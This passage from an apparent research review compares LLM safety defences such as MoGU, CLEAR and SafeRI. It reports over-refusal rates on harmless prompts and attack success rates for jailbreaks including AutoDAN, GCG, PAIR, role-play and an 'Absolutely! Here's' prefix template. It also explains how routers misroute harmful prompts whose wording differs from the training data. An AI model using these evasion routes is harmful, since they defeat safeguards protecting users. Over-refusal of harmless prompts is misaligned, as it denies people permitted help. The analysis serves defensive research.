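The quality grades provide a rough check on whether the replies counted as refusals were real refusals. In the 2025 results, ICD raised Llama 2's refusal rate by 76 percentage points and lowered its average grade by 1.44, or about 1.9 points per additional refusal. At that rate, the 10-percentage-point increase on Phi-3.5-mini under V2 should have lowered the average grade by about 0.2, but the grade rose by 0.02. Many of those 82 extra replies probably contained a stock refusal phrase but still answered the question. On Vicuna under the first MoGU, the refusal rate rose by 17 percentage points and the average grade fell by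 0.26, or about 1.5 points per additional refusal, which suggests that most of these refusals were real.

Counting refusals by matching a list of words can also miss harm to the replies. In 2025, SafeDecoding raised Vicuna's refusal rate by 35.5 percentage points, and the average grade fell from 4.23 to 2.56. If every extra refusal had received the lowest possible grade, the average would have fallen by about 1.15, but it fell by 1.67. Either some refusals used words outside the list, or SafeDecoding also made the remaining answers worse.

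### Why ordinary questions are a weak test

Unlike XSTest, Just-Eval has few questions that resemble harmful requests, and its questions are close to the general instructions on which MoGU's router trained.

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) shows that a defence's results on ordinary tasks and on over-refusal tests can differ widely. It studies diffusion language models, which write a reply by gradually filling in masked positions instead of going from left to right. It tests each defence on science, mathematics and coding tasks and on 180 harmless XSTest prompts, and a separate model, WildGuard, judges which replies are refusals. The results for LLaDA 8B include two defences that only add text to the prompt and two that use a linear probe on hidden states to trigger a fixed refusal.

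| Defence | Refusals on ordinary tasks | Refusals on harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| Self-Reminder (adds a safety reminder) | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO (adds a learned defensive suffix) | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| Probe on the prompt | 0.37% | 12.22% |
| Probe on the still-empty reply | 0.19% | 20.00% |

All four defences add almost no refusals on ordinary tasks. On XSTest, however, the model refused 51 of the 180 prompts with RPO, compared with 22 when undefended. RPO refused less than Self-Reminder on ordinary tasks but more on XSTest, and the two probes also switched order. A developer who used ordinary tasks to choose within either pair would have picked the defence that over-refuses more.

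None of these defences is a routed adapter, and diffusion models work differently from the models in the MoGU studies. But the probe on the prompt resembles a router, since it is a linear classifier on hidden states. On the three models that Hazimeh and colleagues tested, it added at most one refusal among the 180 XSTest prompts. A linear classifier can therefore use hidden states to separate many lookalike prompts from harmful ones, at least when it is trained on 2,048 suitable examples.

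The crudest defences over-refuse even on everyday prompts. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares several defences on XSTest and on Open Assistant, a collection of everyday prompts. A filter that blocks improbable-looking text refused a very large share of the Open Assistant prompts. Over-refusal was still consistently worse on XSTest, where a defence called Self-Defend fully refused more than half of the harmless prompts on a Gemma model. A defence could also behave very differently from one model to another, so a low refusal rate on Llama 2 is weak evidence of a low rate on Qwen2.

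Du and colleagues did not evaluate MoGU on XSTest or OR-Bench, and a limited search found no independent test on either. The best-known routed design therefore appears to have no published results on the kind of prompt that causes most over-refusal.

### Gated adapters on lookalike prompts

*CLEAR* does include XSTest. It compares the gated model with the base model, with full fine-tuning and with an always-on adapter:

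| Version | Llama 3 8B: harmless refused | Llama 3 8B: harmful refused | Gemma 2 2B: harmless refused | Gemma 2 2B: harmful refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.80% | 88.50% | 4.80% | 48.50% |
| Full fine-tuning | 10.80% | 94.00% | 5.20% | 90.00% |
| Always-on adapter | 6.40% | 82.50% | 4.40% | 88.50% |
| Gated adapter | 4.80% | 92.50% | 9.60% | 96.00% |

On Llama 3, the gated adapter refused more harmless prompts than the base model but fewer than both alternatives. On Gemma 2, it refused more than any of the other three versions, and more than twice as many as the always-on adapter.

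These rates rest on 250 prompts, so the gaps are small in absolute terms. The gated adapter refused 12 harmless prompts on Llama 3 and the always-on adapter refused 16. Treating the prompts as a random sample and the two results as independent, the standard error of a difference between two rates p₁ and p₂ is:

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/250 + p₂(1 − p₂)/250 )

On Llama 3, the gap between 4.8% and 6.4% is 1.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.1, so chance could easily account for the gate's advantage. On Gemma 2, the gap between 9.6% and 4.4% is 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.3, so the evidence that gating did worse there is stronger than the evidence that it did better on Llama 3. The gate's six-point lead over full fine-tuning on Llama 3, with a standard error of 2.4, is also unlikely to be chance.

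Gemma's result partly reflects a model that is more cautious overall. The gated version refused 15 more harmful prompts than the always-on version, but also 13 more harmless ones, so it moved along the usual trade-off between safety and over-refusal instead of improving it.

*CLEAR* also trains its gated adapter only on harmful prompts, whereas the always-on adapter appears to have trained on the whole data set, about half of which is harmless. If so, only the always-on adapter has learned when to answer from harmless prompts with proper answers, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Training one adapter on both kinds of prompt and running it with and without a gate would isolate that effect.

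On other models, *CLEAR* compares the gated version only with its starting model. Refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 16.4% to 20.8% on Qwen2.5 3B, from 4.0% to 6.4% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 2.0% to 9.2% on P-SACPO, a safety-trained descendant of the Alpaca model. Refusals fell by two prompts on Qwen2.5 1.5B, which already refused nearly half of them. Including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the gated adapter raised over-refusal on five of six models, and the average change across all six was an increase of 3.3 percentage points.

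Some defences without a gate refuse less often. A version of Llama 3 8B whose training redirects the hidden states behind harmful answers refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts, fewer than the base model did. It was considerably less safe than CLEAR on HarmBench, so neither is better on both measures.

### What counts as a refusal on XSTest

For XSTest, *CLEAR* labels a reply as a refusal if it begins with a standard phrase such as "I cannot" or "I apologize", and as full compliance otherwise. CLEAR's training replies include redirections and general safety advice as well as refusals. If a user asks how to kill a Python process and the reply starts with advice on where to seek help in a crisis, *CLEAR* would label it as full compliance.

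On Llama 3, the always-on adapter refused 82.5% of harmful XSTest prompts by the phrase list's count, against 88.5% for the base model. But on HarmBench, where a trained classifier judges the content of the reply, the adapter gave no harmful answers. The most likely explanation is that it often refuses in words the phrase list does not cover. If so, the list also misses some refusals of harmless prompts, and both adapters over-refuse more than the table shows. The base model's figure is probably more accurate, because the base model was never trained on these replies.

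Other researchers have moved away from phrase matching for this reason. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses GPT-4o to label XSTest replies and instructs it to count polite explanations that redirect the user as refusals. *When the Defense Writes the Refusal* (2026), an audit of defences for models that process images, treats keyword scores as a proxy and keeps them separate from refusal and harm labels. Keyword scores are especially risky when comparing defences whose refusals are worded differently, because wording may account for part of the measured difference.

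### SafeRI and its always-on version

Ma and colleagues report one combined XSTest score, the share of all 450 prompts that the model handles correctly, answering the harmless ones and refusing the harmful ones. They also average the model's scores on three tests of general ability with images. MMBench and BLINK use multiple-choice questions, and MM-Vet uses free-form answers. Higher is better for both the XSTest score and the average.

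| Model | Score | Base model | SafeRI | Always-on adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | XSTest | 90.50 | 90.50 | 81.33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | General ability | 67.85 | 67.64 | 60.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | XSTest | 90.22 | 89.00 | 79.78 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General ability | 66.32 | 64.85 | 57.17 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | XSTest | 87.78 | 89.50 | 69.33 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | General ability | 61.05 | 62.21 | 44.82 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | XSTest | 89.56 | 85.50 | 81.10 |
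| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | General ability | 59.45 | 58.93 | 54.84 |

SafeRI beat its always-on version on XSTest by 4 to 20 points. Compared with the base models, it was level with one, better than one and worse than two.

The combined score doesn't separate refusals of harmless prompts from answers to harmful ones, but the always-on results allow an estimate. Qwen3.5-9B scored 81.33% on 450 prompts, which is 84 errors. The always-on adapter refused nearly every prompt in the other harmful test sets, so most of these errors are probably refusals of harmless prompts. If all of them are, the model refused 84 of the 250 harmless prompts, or 34%. The same calculation for Qwen3.5-2B gives 138 errors and a refusal rate of at most 55% on harmless prompts.

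The gated scores of 89.00%, 89.50%, 85.50% and 90.50% do not match any whole number of prompts out of 450, even when averaged over three runs. All four are multiples of half a point, as they would be on a set of 200 prompts. The base and always-on scores match whole counts out of 450, except for the base score on Qwen3.5-9B. Ma and colleagues may have scored SafeRI on a different subset or with a different formula. This probably does not explain the large gap between SafeRI and the always-on adapter, but it makes the differences of one to four points between SafeRI and the base model uncertain.

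The always-on version is also a weak baseline. It uses SafeRI's own adapter, which was trained only to break off a half-written harmful answer and continue safely, and runs it from the first token of every reply, a situation it wasn't trained for. The results show that this adapter needs its gate, but they leave open how SafeRI would compare with an adapter designed to stay on.

### The cost to general ability

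Gating protects general ability more reliably than it prevents over-refusal. In *CLEAR*, the base Llama 3 model solved 75.06% of GSM8K math problems. The gated version solved 73.46%, compared with 66.72% with the always-on adapter and 66.34% after full fine-tuning. The gate avoided about four fifths of the always-on adapter's loss on Llama 3 and about two fifths on Gemma 2. The gated versions of four Qwen2.5 models scored within about one percentage point of their base models, and the largest, with 7 billion weights, matched its base model exactly.

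The gated models also stayed close to their base models on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. But on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, the gated Llama 3 scored 63.62%, about three points below the base model and slightly below the always-on adapter (64.18%) and full fine-tuning (63.86%). This may be because MMLU includes harmless questions on subjects such as virology and computer security that raise the gate's score and activate the adapter.

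SafeRI's general averages follow a similar pattern, moving by between −1.5 and +1.2 points while the always-on adapter lost between 4.6 and 16.2. Some individual tests shifted more. On Qwen3.5-2B, SafeRI gained nine points on MMBench and lost more than four on MM-Vet. A system that leaves the base model alone on ordinary questions should produce neither change, so the gate must have opened on some of those questions.

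Ma and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the whole model to assign a higher probability to the safer of two replies. It lowered the general average by 14 to 23 points. The always-on adapter lowered it less than DPO did on all four models, so an adapter reduces the loss in general performance even without a gate.

Apart from the GSM8K results on reasoning models, the evidence on how MoGU affects general ability is mostly quality grades. These stayed near the base model's, except on some smaller models and, with the first version of MoGU, on Vicuna and Qwen2.

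### Whether the adapter needs a gate at all

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* challenges the premise of routing. It measures how much general ability each model lost when given an always-on adapter trained only on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe replies.

| Model | Version | Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Math (MATH-500) | Code (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
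| Qwen2.5 7B | Base model | 7.65 | 70.43 | 71.2 | 80.94 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Always-on adapter | 7.64 | 69.47 | 70.2 | 81.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base model | 7.43 | 54.48 | 45.8 | 68.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Always-on adapter | 7.31 | 53.49 | 45.6 | 68.40 |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 6.55 | 56.81 | 10.0 | 40.24 |
| Mistral 7B | Always-on adapter | 6.20 | 53.36 | 12.6 | 40.21 |

With the adapter always on, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 lost at most one point on any test. Mistral lost more, about 5% of its conversation score and 6% of its knowledge score. Full fine-tuning on the same 4,000 examples did far more damage, cutting Llama 3.1's MMLU score from 54.48 to 9.34. Inspection showed that the fully tuned models often refused harmless instructions. If an always-on adapter lowers scores this little, adding a gate can improve them only slightly.

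The study explains the result with the geometry of the weight matrices. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as W = USVᵀ, where the columns of V are the input directions to which the matrix responds and S gives the strength of each response. If V₀ holds the strongest eight directions of the original matrix and V_Δ those of the adapter's correction, the entries of V_ΔᵀV₀ measure their overlap, with absolute values from 0 for perpendicular directions to 1 for identical ones. The largest entries were typically below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. The adapter therefore responds to input directions that have little effect on the original matrix's output.

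A low overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because an adapter with no special relation to safety could score below 0.1 by chance. Two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have a typical overlap of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and the largest of several thousand such overlaps would be around 0.06. Full fine-tuning does give a different result, but that may be only because it disturbs the strongest directions.

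The same study found that the adapter shifted the model's hidden states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless instructions, and more on jailbreaks. An adapter's correction is *BAh*, so it is close to zero when the hidden state *h* has only a small component in the row space of *A*. If harmless requests produce such states, the adapter acts as its own gate and no router needs to be trained.

This conflicts with *CLEAR*, where always-on adapters lost about eight points of general ability, and with Ma and colleagues, whose always-on adapters lost between five and sixteen. Differences in training probably explain much of the gap. *CLEAR* used 261,559 examples, about 65 times as many as SafeRI, and SafeRI's adapter learned to interrupt answers.

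The fine-tuning baseline in the MoGU studies is an intermediate case. In 2024 Du and colleagues implemented it as an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on the data they had built for MoGU, and the 2025 baseline seems to be the same. In the 2025 study, it refused 15.88% of the ordinary questions on Llama 2 and 5.63% on Vicuna, slightly fewer than the base models and, on Vicuna, far fewer than the first MoGU. On Falcon it refused 11.13%, more than twice the base rate, and its quality grade fell from 3.33 to 2.44. On Vicuna it stopped far fewer jailbreaks than MoGU did, so its low refusal rate there came partly from weaker protection.

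The argument for always-on adapters still lacks direct evidence on over-refusal. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* tests conversation, knowledge, math and code, but a model could pass all of those tests while refusing harmless questions that mention killing or weapons. The closest evidence comes from *CLEAR*, whose always-on adapter refused nine more harmless XSTest prompts than the base model on Llama 3 and one fewer on Gemma 2.

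## Resistance to standard jailbreak tests

Routed models resist most fixed sets of attack prompts much better than the models they started from, and the gains are largest for models that were easy to jailbreak. They do less well against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, and against harmful requests from a different source than the training data.

### MoGU against five jailbreaks

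In 2024 Du and colleagues tested Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon against five jailbreaks: AutoDAN, GCG, PAIR, the SAP30 role-play and a template instructing the model to start its reply with "Absolutely! Here's". The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over the five, with GPT-4's average harmfulness rating (1 to 5) in brackets. The always-on adapter is an ordinary LoRA adapter trained on MoGU's data. Self-Examine prompts the model to judge its own replies and replaces any it judges harmful.

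| Defence | Vicuna | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.60% (4.67) | 70.60% (3.70) |
| Always-on adapter | 35.40% (3.59) | 21.20% (1.56) |
| Input classifier | 16.20% (2.59) | 28.80% (2.05) |
| Self-Examine | 5.60% (1.27) | 54.00% (3.02) |
| ICD | 37.60% (4.39) | 2.40% (1.09) |
| SafeDecoding | 16.00% (1.44) | 1.00% (1.01) |
| MoGU | 3.20% (1.25) | 11.00% (1.33) |

MoGU has the lowest attack success rate on Vicuna. On Falcon, SafeDecoding and ICD stop more attacks than MoGU, though SafeDecoding does so by refusing nearly everything, including ordinary questions. Llama 2 had little room for improvement, and MoGU reduced the number of successful jailbreak prompts on it from 7 to 1 out of 350.

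The comparison with the always-on adapter matters most for judging routing, because both systems were trained on the same 600 instructions. MoGU let through about a tenth as many attacks as the always-on adapter on Vicuna and about half as many on Falcon. MoGU's weight penalty, which the always-on adapter lacks, probably explains much of the difference.

MoGU's lead over SafeDecoding on Vicuna depends on one template, the "Absolutely!" prompts. SafeDecoding had an ASR of 56% on these, worse than the undefended model's 39%. Without that template, the average ASR is 6% for SafeDecoding and 4% for MoGU, a difference of four successful attacks out of 250.

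Most of MoGU's failures on Falcon came from AutoDAN, which succeeded on 16 of 50 prompts, and PAIR, which succeeded on 9 of 50. Most of the AutoDAN failures were harmful replies. The 50 replies to AutoDAN had an average harmfulness of 1.88, the same as if 11 had the top rating of 5 and 39 had a rating of 1.

### Phrase matching and small samples

To compute ASR, Du and colleagues count a reply as safe if it contains any of 29 phrases. These include "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", but also "illegal", "unethical" and "As an". A reply that gives full instructions and then warns that the act is illegal would therefore count as safe.

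The list can also count harmless responses as successful attacks. Retokenization, a defence that changes how the model splits a prompt into tokens, raised Falcon's ASR under AutoDAN from 78% to 84% but lowered the harmfulness rating from 3.98 to 1.30. Falcon was probably writing confused text that neither refused nor helped. A similar problem explains at least part of SafeDecoding's 56% on the "Absolutely!" template, since harmfulness there fell from 4.79 to 2.46.

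MoGU improves on both measures, so its main result is not an artefact of phrase matching. Small differences between defences are less certain. With 50 prompts for each optimisation attack, even 0 successful attacks out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The 2025 study reports 110 prompts each for SAP30 and "Absolutely!", but its rates on these sets are all whole percentages, which fits the 100 prompts per set in the 2024 study.

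### Harmful requests from a different source

MoGU's harmful training instructions come from AdvBench, and so does much of the test. The test includes held-out AdvBench instructions, and its jailbreak prompts also appear to be largely AdvBench requests with jailbreak text added. In the examples that Du and colleagues print, the same request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities appears on its own, inside a SAP30 role-play and before the "Absolutely!" instruction.

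The exception is a set of 200 harmful requests from Just-Eval, on which MoGU did much worse. On Falcon, it lowered ASR from 55.91% to 0.91% on AdvBench, but only from 23.50% to 17.50% on the Just-Eval requests. The always-on adapter's ASR on the same requests was 1.00%.

Dolphin and Baichuan2 showed the same weakness. Dolphin, a Llama 2 derivative that had not undergone a safety review, answered almost every harmful request before MoGU was applied. Baichuan2 has a different architecture from the Llama models.

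| Test | Dolphin, no defence | Dolphin, MoGU | Baichuan2, no defence | Baichuan2, MoGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.91% | 2.73% | 8.64% | 0.91% |
| Just-Eval harmful requests | 93.00% | 65.50% | 0.00% | 7.50% |
| SAP30 | 99.00% | 0.00% | 64.00% | 0.00% |
| "Absolutely!" template | 93.00% | 15.00% | 23.00% | 8.00% |

Dolphin with MoGU refused nearly all of the AdvBench requests but answered 131 of the 200 from Just-Eval. Baichuan2 had no failures without MoGU and 15 with it, probably because the router gave the glad expert too much weight.

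The router may have learned to recognise AdvBench's style along with its harmfulness. AdvBench instructions are typically commands, such as "Write a script", while the Just-Eval example printed in the paper is a question about torture techniques. The harmless training instructions came from a different collection, Alpaca, so any difference between the two collections would have helped the router during training. Dolphin would be especially prone to this problem because a model without safety training may represent harmfulness less clearly. Du and colleagues do not report the router's weights on the Just-Eval requests, so it is uncertain whether this happened.

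### MoGU V2 on eleven models

Du and colleagues (2025) cover more models and give the rate for every attack. Averaging their results over all eleven models shows which tests each version handles well.

| Test | Base models | First MoGU | MoGU V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 12.9% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Just-Eval harmful requests | 16.0% | 16.2% | 6.2% |
| AutoDAN | 26.5% | 11.4% | 4.0% |
| GCG | 26.7% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
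| PAIR | 48.4% | 34.2% | 27.1% |
| SAP30 | 28.3% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| "Absolutely!" template | 32.9% | 13.1% | 4.6% |

On average, the first MoGU gave no protection against the Just-Eval requests. Much of this comes from Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 5.0% to 62.5%. MoGU V2 more than halves the average ASR, but two models still end up above their starting rates, with Qwen2.5-0.5B at 12.5% and Qwen2.5-1.5B rising from 3.0% to 8.0%. On AdvBench, V2 keeps ASR below 1% on every model.

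V2's average ASR on Falcon across the seven tests is 6.56%. The next table gives the same average for the small and reasoning models, along with the PAIR results.

| Model | Average, base | Average, first MoGU | Average, V2 | PAIR, base | PAIR, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 43.70% | 36.98% | 13.79% | 72% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 17.35% | 10.00% | 8.43% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 12.28% | 13.93% | 5.78% | 56% | 36% |
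| Phi-3.5-mini | 13.12% | 4.71% | 1.71% | 48% | 10% |
| R1-Qwen 1.5B | 43.83% | 29.79% | 14.50% | 54% | 30% |
| R1-Qwen 7B | 22.99% | 16.64% | 5.00% | 50% | 24% |

V2 lowered the average across the seven tests on all six models, whereas the first MoGU made Qwen2.5 3B slightly less safe. But PAIR still succeeds against most of these models on at least a quarter of its prompts, and against Mistral on 46%. The average hides this because several of the other attacks almost never succeed against V2.

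PAIR's prompts are hard to tell from ordinary requests. The printed example casts the reader as a security expert hired by a private company to assess a government database, then asks for a plan to break into it. It has none of GCG's gibberish, and its opening could come from a genuine client. A router trained on 300 blunt commands has had no similar examples in training.

### Recovery after ordinary fine-tuning

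Du and colleagues also compared V2 with three other ways to repair fine-tuned Llama 2 models. One mixes 1,000 safety examples into the fine-tuning data, another projects some of the fine-tuned weights into a safety-related subspace, and the third, Resta, adds a set of safety weights back to the fine-tuned model.

| Version of Llama 2 | ASR | Harmfulness | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.12% | 1.23 | 41.60% |
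| After fine-tuning | 60.73% | 3.45 | 66.00% |
| Safety examples mixed in | 35.27% | 2.51 | 66.80% |
| Projected weights | 42.64% | 2.88 | 57.20% |
| Resta | 49.00% | 2.87 | 64.20% |
| MoGU V2 | 7.27% | 1.25 | 65.20% |

V2 brought ASR almost back to its level before fine-tuning while keeping nearly all of the accuracy gain. On Qwen2, fine-tuning raised ASR from 19.06% to 68.64%, and V2 lowered it to 6.06%, making the repaired model even safer than the original.

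Fine-tuning increased harmfulness most under jailbreaks. On Llama 2, the harmfulness rating rose only from 1.04 to 2.06 on plain AdvBench requests, but from 1.00 to 4.41 under SAP30. V2 brought the SAP30 rating down to 1.02, even though the fine-tuned model writes everything after the first five tokens. This suggests that the fine-tuned model still tends to continue a refusal once the reply has begun with one.

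These averages cover six tests instead of seven. Du and colleagues dropped GCG because the fine-tuned models answered its prompts incoherently, and they replaced the Just-Eval requests with 220 from another collection, CatQA. V2 handled the CatQA requests well, with harmfulness ratings of 1.00 on Llama 2 and 1.15 on Qwen2, although its training set has no harmful requests from that collection. This counts somewhat against the idea that MoGU only recognises AdvBench. However, the Just-Eval requests had caused the most trouble on other models, so these results don't show whether V2 fixes the weakness there. Du and colleagues also measured accuracy on the new task but not refusals of harmless requests.

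### Where the attack prompts came from

Attackers who know about a defence can adjust their prompts until one works, so it matters whether researchers generated the test prompts against the routed model or took them from an earlier collection. The evidence suggests that MoGU used an earlier collection. In 2024, before MoGU, Xu and colleagues' SafeDecoding used GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR to generate attack prompts from 50 AdvBench requests for each model it studied. MoGU also has 50 prompts for each of these attacks, and it refers readers to the published SafeDecoding attack set for an example of an AutoDAN prompt.

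The results also fit this account. AutoDAN succeeded 32% of the time on Vicuna and 78% on Falcon, both with no defence and with the input classifier. The undefended success rates for AutoDAN and GCG on Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon are also identical in the 2024 and 2025 studies. Du and colleagues do not explicitly say that they reused the prompts, but fresh attacks on each defended model would be unlikely to produce such matches.

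Reusing attack strings weakens the GCG results most, because GCG fits its string of tokens to the exact weights of one model. Almost any change to those weights might break the string, whether or not the router recognises the request as harmful. The always-on adapter, which has no router, lowered GCG's success on Falcon from 72% to 16%. A control with an adapter trained on unrelated data would show how much of MoGU's gain comes from this fragility. Fragility cannot explain the whole gain, because MoGU also stopped nearly all SAP30 and "Absolutely!" template attacks on Vicuna and Falcon, and those attacks are not fitted to a model's weights.

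Some prompts can't show whether the defence works because they also failed without it. Without the defence, GCG never succeeded on the 1.5B and 3B Qwen2.5 models, and AutoDAN never succeeded on Phi-3.5-mini or the larger R1 model. Attacks optimised against those models would probably have worked at least occasionally, so the prompts may have been optimised against older models.

Studies often reuse jailbreak prompts because generating new ones is resource-intensive. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) uses released prompts for several attacks where available. It runs PAIR against Vicuna, which is easier to jailbreak and therefore needs fewer attempts. It also includes newer attacks that the MoGU studies lack, including ReNeLLM, DRA and AutoDAN-Turbo.

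### Gated adapters on HarmBench

*CLEAR* scores replies with HarmBench's classifier, so stock phrases do not affect the result. The rates are multiples of 0.25 percentage points, which is consistent with testing on HarmBench's 400 text behaviours.

| Model | Base model | Full fine-tuning | Always-on adapter | CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 32.25% | 2.00% | 0.00% | 0.50% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.50% | 0.00% | 1.00% | 0.00% |

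On Llama 3, CLEAR cut the number of harmful replies from 129 to 2 out of 400, and the always-on adapter cut it to zero. A difference of two replies is too small to distinguish CLEAR from the always-on adapter, so the gate reduced safety little, if at all, in this test, and did not improve it. On four Qwen2.5 models, the attack success rate was between 6.25% and 29.00% before CLEAR. CLEAR lowered it to 0.25% on the three smaller models and 2.00% on the largest.

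The classifier's instructions don't count vague or very short replies as successful attacks, so a model that answers harmful prompts badly can look safe. P-SACPO, the safety-trained descendant of Alpaca, had a HarmBench ASR of 0.50% with CLEAR, but phrase matching found that it refused only 46% of XSTest's harmful prompts. It may have redirected the others in words that phrase matching missed, or answered them too vaguely to count as successful attacks.

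*CLEAR* describes no jailbreak in this test. The model receives each harmful behaviour as an ordinary prompt, so the result shows that CLEAR refuses plain harmful requests. CLEAR's training data included thousands of disguised harmful requests, whereas MoGU trained only on plain ones and was tested mainly on jailbreaks. *CLEAR* lists as a limitation that unfamiliar jailbreak styles may get past the gate. Its one adaptive test attacks the hidden states directly instead of changing the wording of the prompts.

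### SafeRI on requests and on PAIR

Ma and colleagues report the share of safe replies, so higher scores are better. They had a language model judge the replies, and they agreed with all 100 of the judgments they checked by hand. SPA-VL and HADES combine text with images, and HADES uses images crafted to strengthen the harmful request.

| Model | Test | Base model | SafeRI | Always-on adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
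| Qwen3.5-9B | SPA-VL | 95.47 | 99.25 | 100.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | AdvBench | 99.62 | 99.42 | 99.62 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | HADES | 94.89 | 98.31 | 100.00 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | SPA-VL | 89.06 | 92.08 | 95.47 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | AdvBench | 90.50 | 93.27 | 94.40 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | HADES | 95.87 | 95.68 | 98.00 |

Both base models already gave mostly safe replies, so SafeRI had little room to improve them. The undefended Qwen model gave unsafe replies to 2 of AdvBench's 520 requests, and SafeRI gave 3. Qwen improved most clearly on SPA-VL, the data set that Ma and colleagues also used to build SafeRI's training examples. The always-on adapter was at least as safe as SafeRI in every row, as expected if the gate sometimes opens too late or not at all.

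Ma and colleagues also ran PAIR on HarmBench requests against Qwen3.5-9B. After one attempt per request, the attack succeeded on 20.00% of requests with the base model and 19.38% with SafeRI. After ten attempts, the rates were 25.31% and 24.06%. These percentages match a set of 320 requests, which would mean SafeRI had two fewer successful attacks after one attempt and four fewer after ten. The standard error of the difference after ten attempts is about 3.4 points, so the 1.25-point improvement could easily be due to chance.

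Ma and colleagues' test is probably harder than the reused prompts in the MoGU studies. They count successes over repeated attempts under the same attack settings for both systems, which suggests that PAIR could respond to each system's replies. SafeRI's recogniser also learned from harmful answers to image questions, and a reply to a fictional security consultant may not resemble those answers until the model has already written the harmful part.

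## How routers fail and how they can be attacked

Unlike an ordinary model, a routed model can fail because its router leaves the safety adapter off. The harm then depends on which model or adapter answers instead. In CLEAR, a prompt with a gate score near 0 gets the base model's reply, so if the gate missed every harmful request, ASR would return to the base model's level. In MoGU, the alternative to the unwilling expert is the glad expert, which Du and colleagues trained to comply, so a misrouted request can get a more harmful answer than the base model would give.

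### Harmful prompts that score as harmless

*CLEAR* puts misrouting first among its limitations, since a harmful prompt with a low score may bypass the safety adapter entirely. How well the gate separates harmful from harmless prompts depends on the size of the model whose hidden states it reads:

| Qwen2.5 model | ROC-AUC of the gate | Average harmful score minus average harmless score |
|---|---|---|
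| 0.5 billion weights | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| 3 billion | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.24 |

In random pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, the gate scores the harmless prompt higher 22% of the time on the smallest model and about 4% of the time on the largest. The last column matters more because the score also sets the adapter's strength. With a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adapter acts only slightly more strongly on the average harmful prompt than on the average harmless one.

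Yet the three smaller models gave harmful answers to only 0.25% of HarmBench requests. Either their gates open partway for most prompts, which is closer to keeping an adapter on all the time at reduced strength than to routing, or the prompts used to measure these gate scores were harder than HarmBench's plain requests.

Unfamiliar prompts are a more serious problem. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the hidden state of a prompt's last token in seven open models. The harmless training examples came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The team then tested the classifiers on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions, and on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on those two is the share of harmful prompts caught.

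| Model | Harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.8% | 2.5% | 6.9% |

Every classifier missed more than half of AdvBench. A larger model did not reliably help. With the same training data, the classifier on Llama 3.1 70B caught 13.0% of HarmBench, less than half the share caught by the one on the 8B model.

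Wang and colleagues conclude that the classifiers had learned the form of the prompts. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Classifiers trained on AdvBench and Alpaca still labelled between 74% and 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and nearly 100%.

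MoGU's router was also trained only on AdvBench and Alpaca, so this result strengthens the suspicion that the router learned AdvBench's style along with harmfulness. CLEAR should be less vulnerable because its training prompts include harmless ones worded like jailbreaks, so its gate cannot rely on wording alone.

Training data probably also explains why results conflict on harmless prompts that look harmful. Wang and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of these prompts in XSTest, while the prompt probe that Hazimeh and colleagues tested on diffusion models added almost no refusals on them.

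A classifier's ranking of prompts holds up better on new data than its accuracy does. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a probe on hidden states with whole datasets left out of training, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.912. But *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites a loss of 8 to 16 AUC points when such classifiers move from familiar to left-out data.

A gate must give attacks high scores, not just rank them above harmless prompts. If harmless prompts score 0.05, familiar attacks 0.90 and a new kind of attack 0.15, the ranking is perfect, but the safety adapter barely acts on the new attack.

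### Repairs for misrouting

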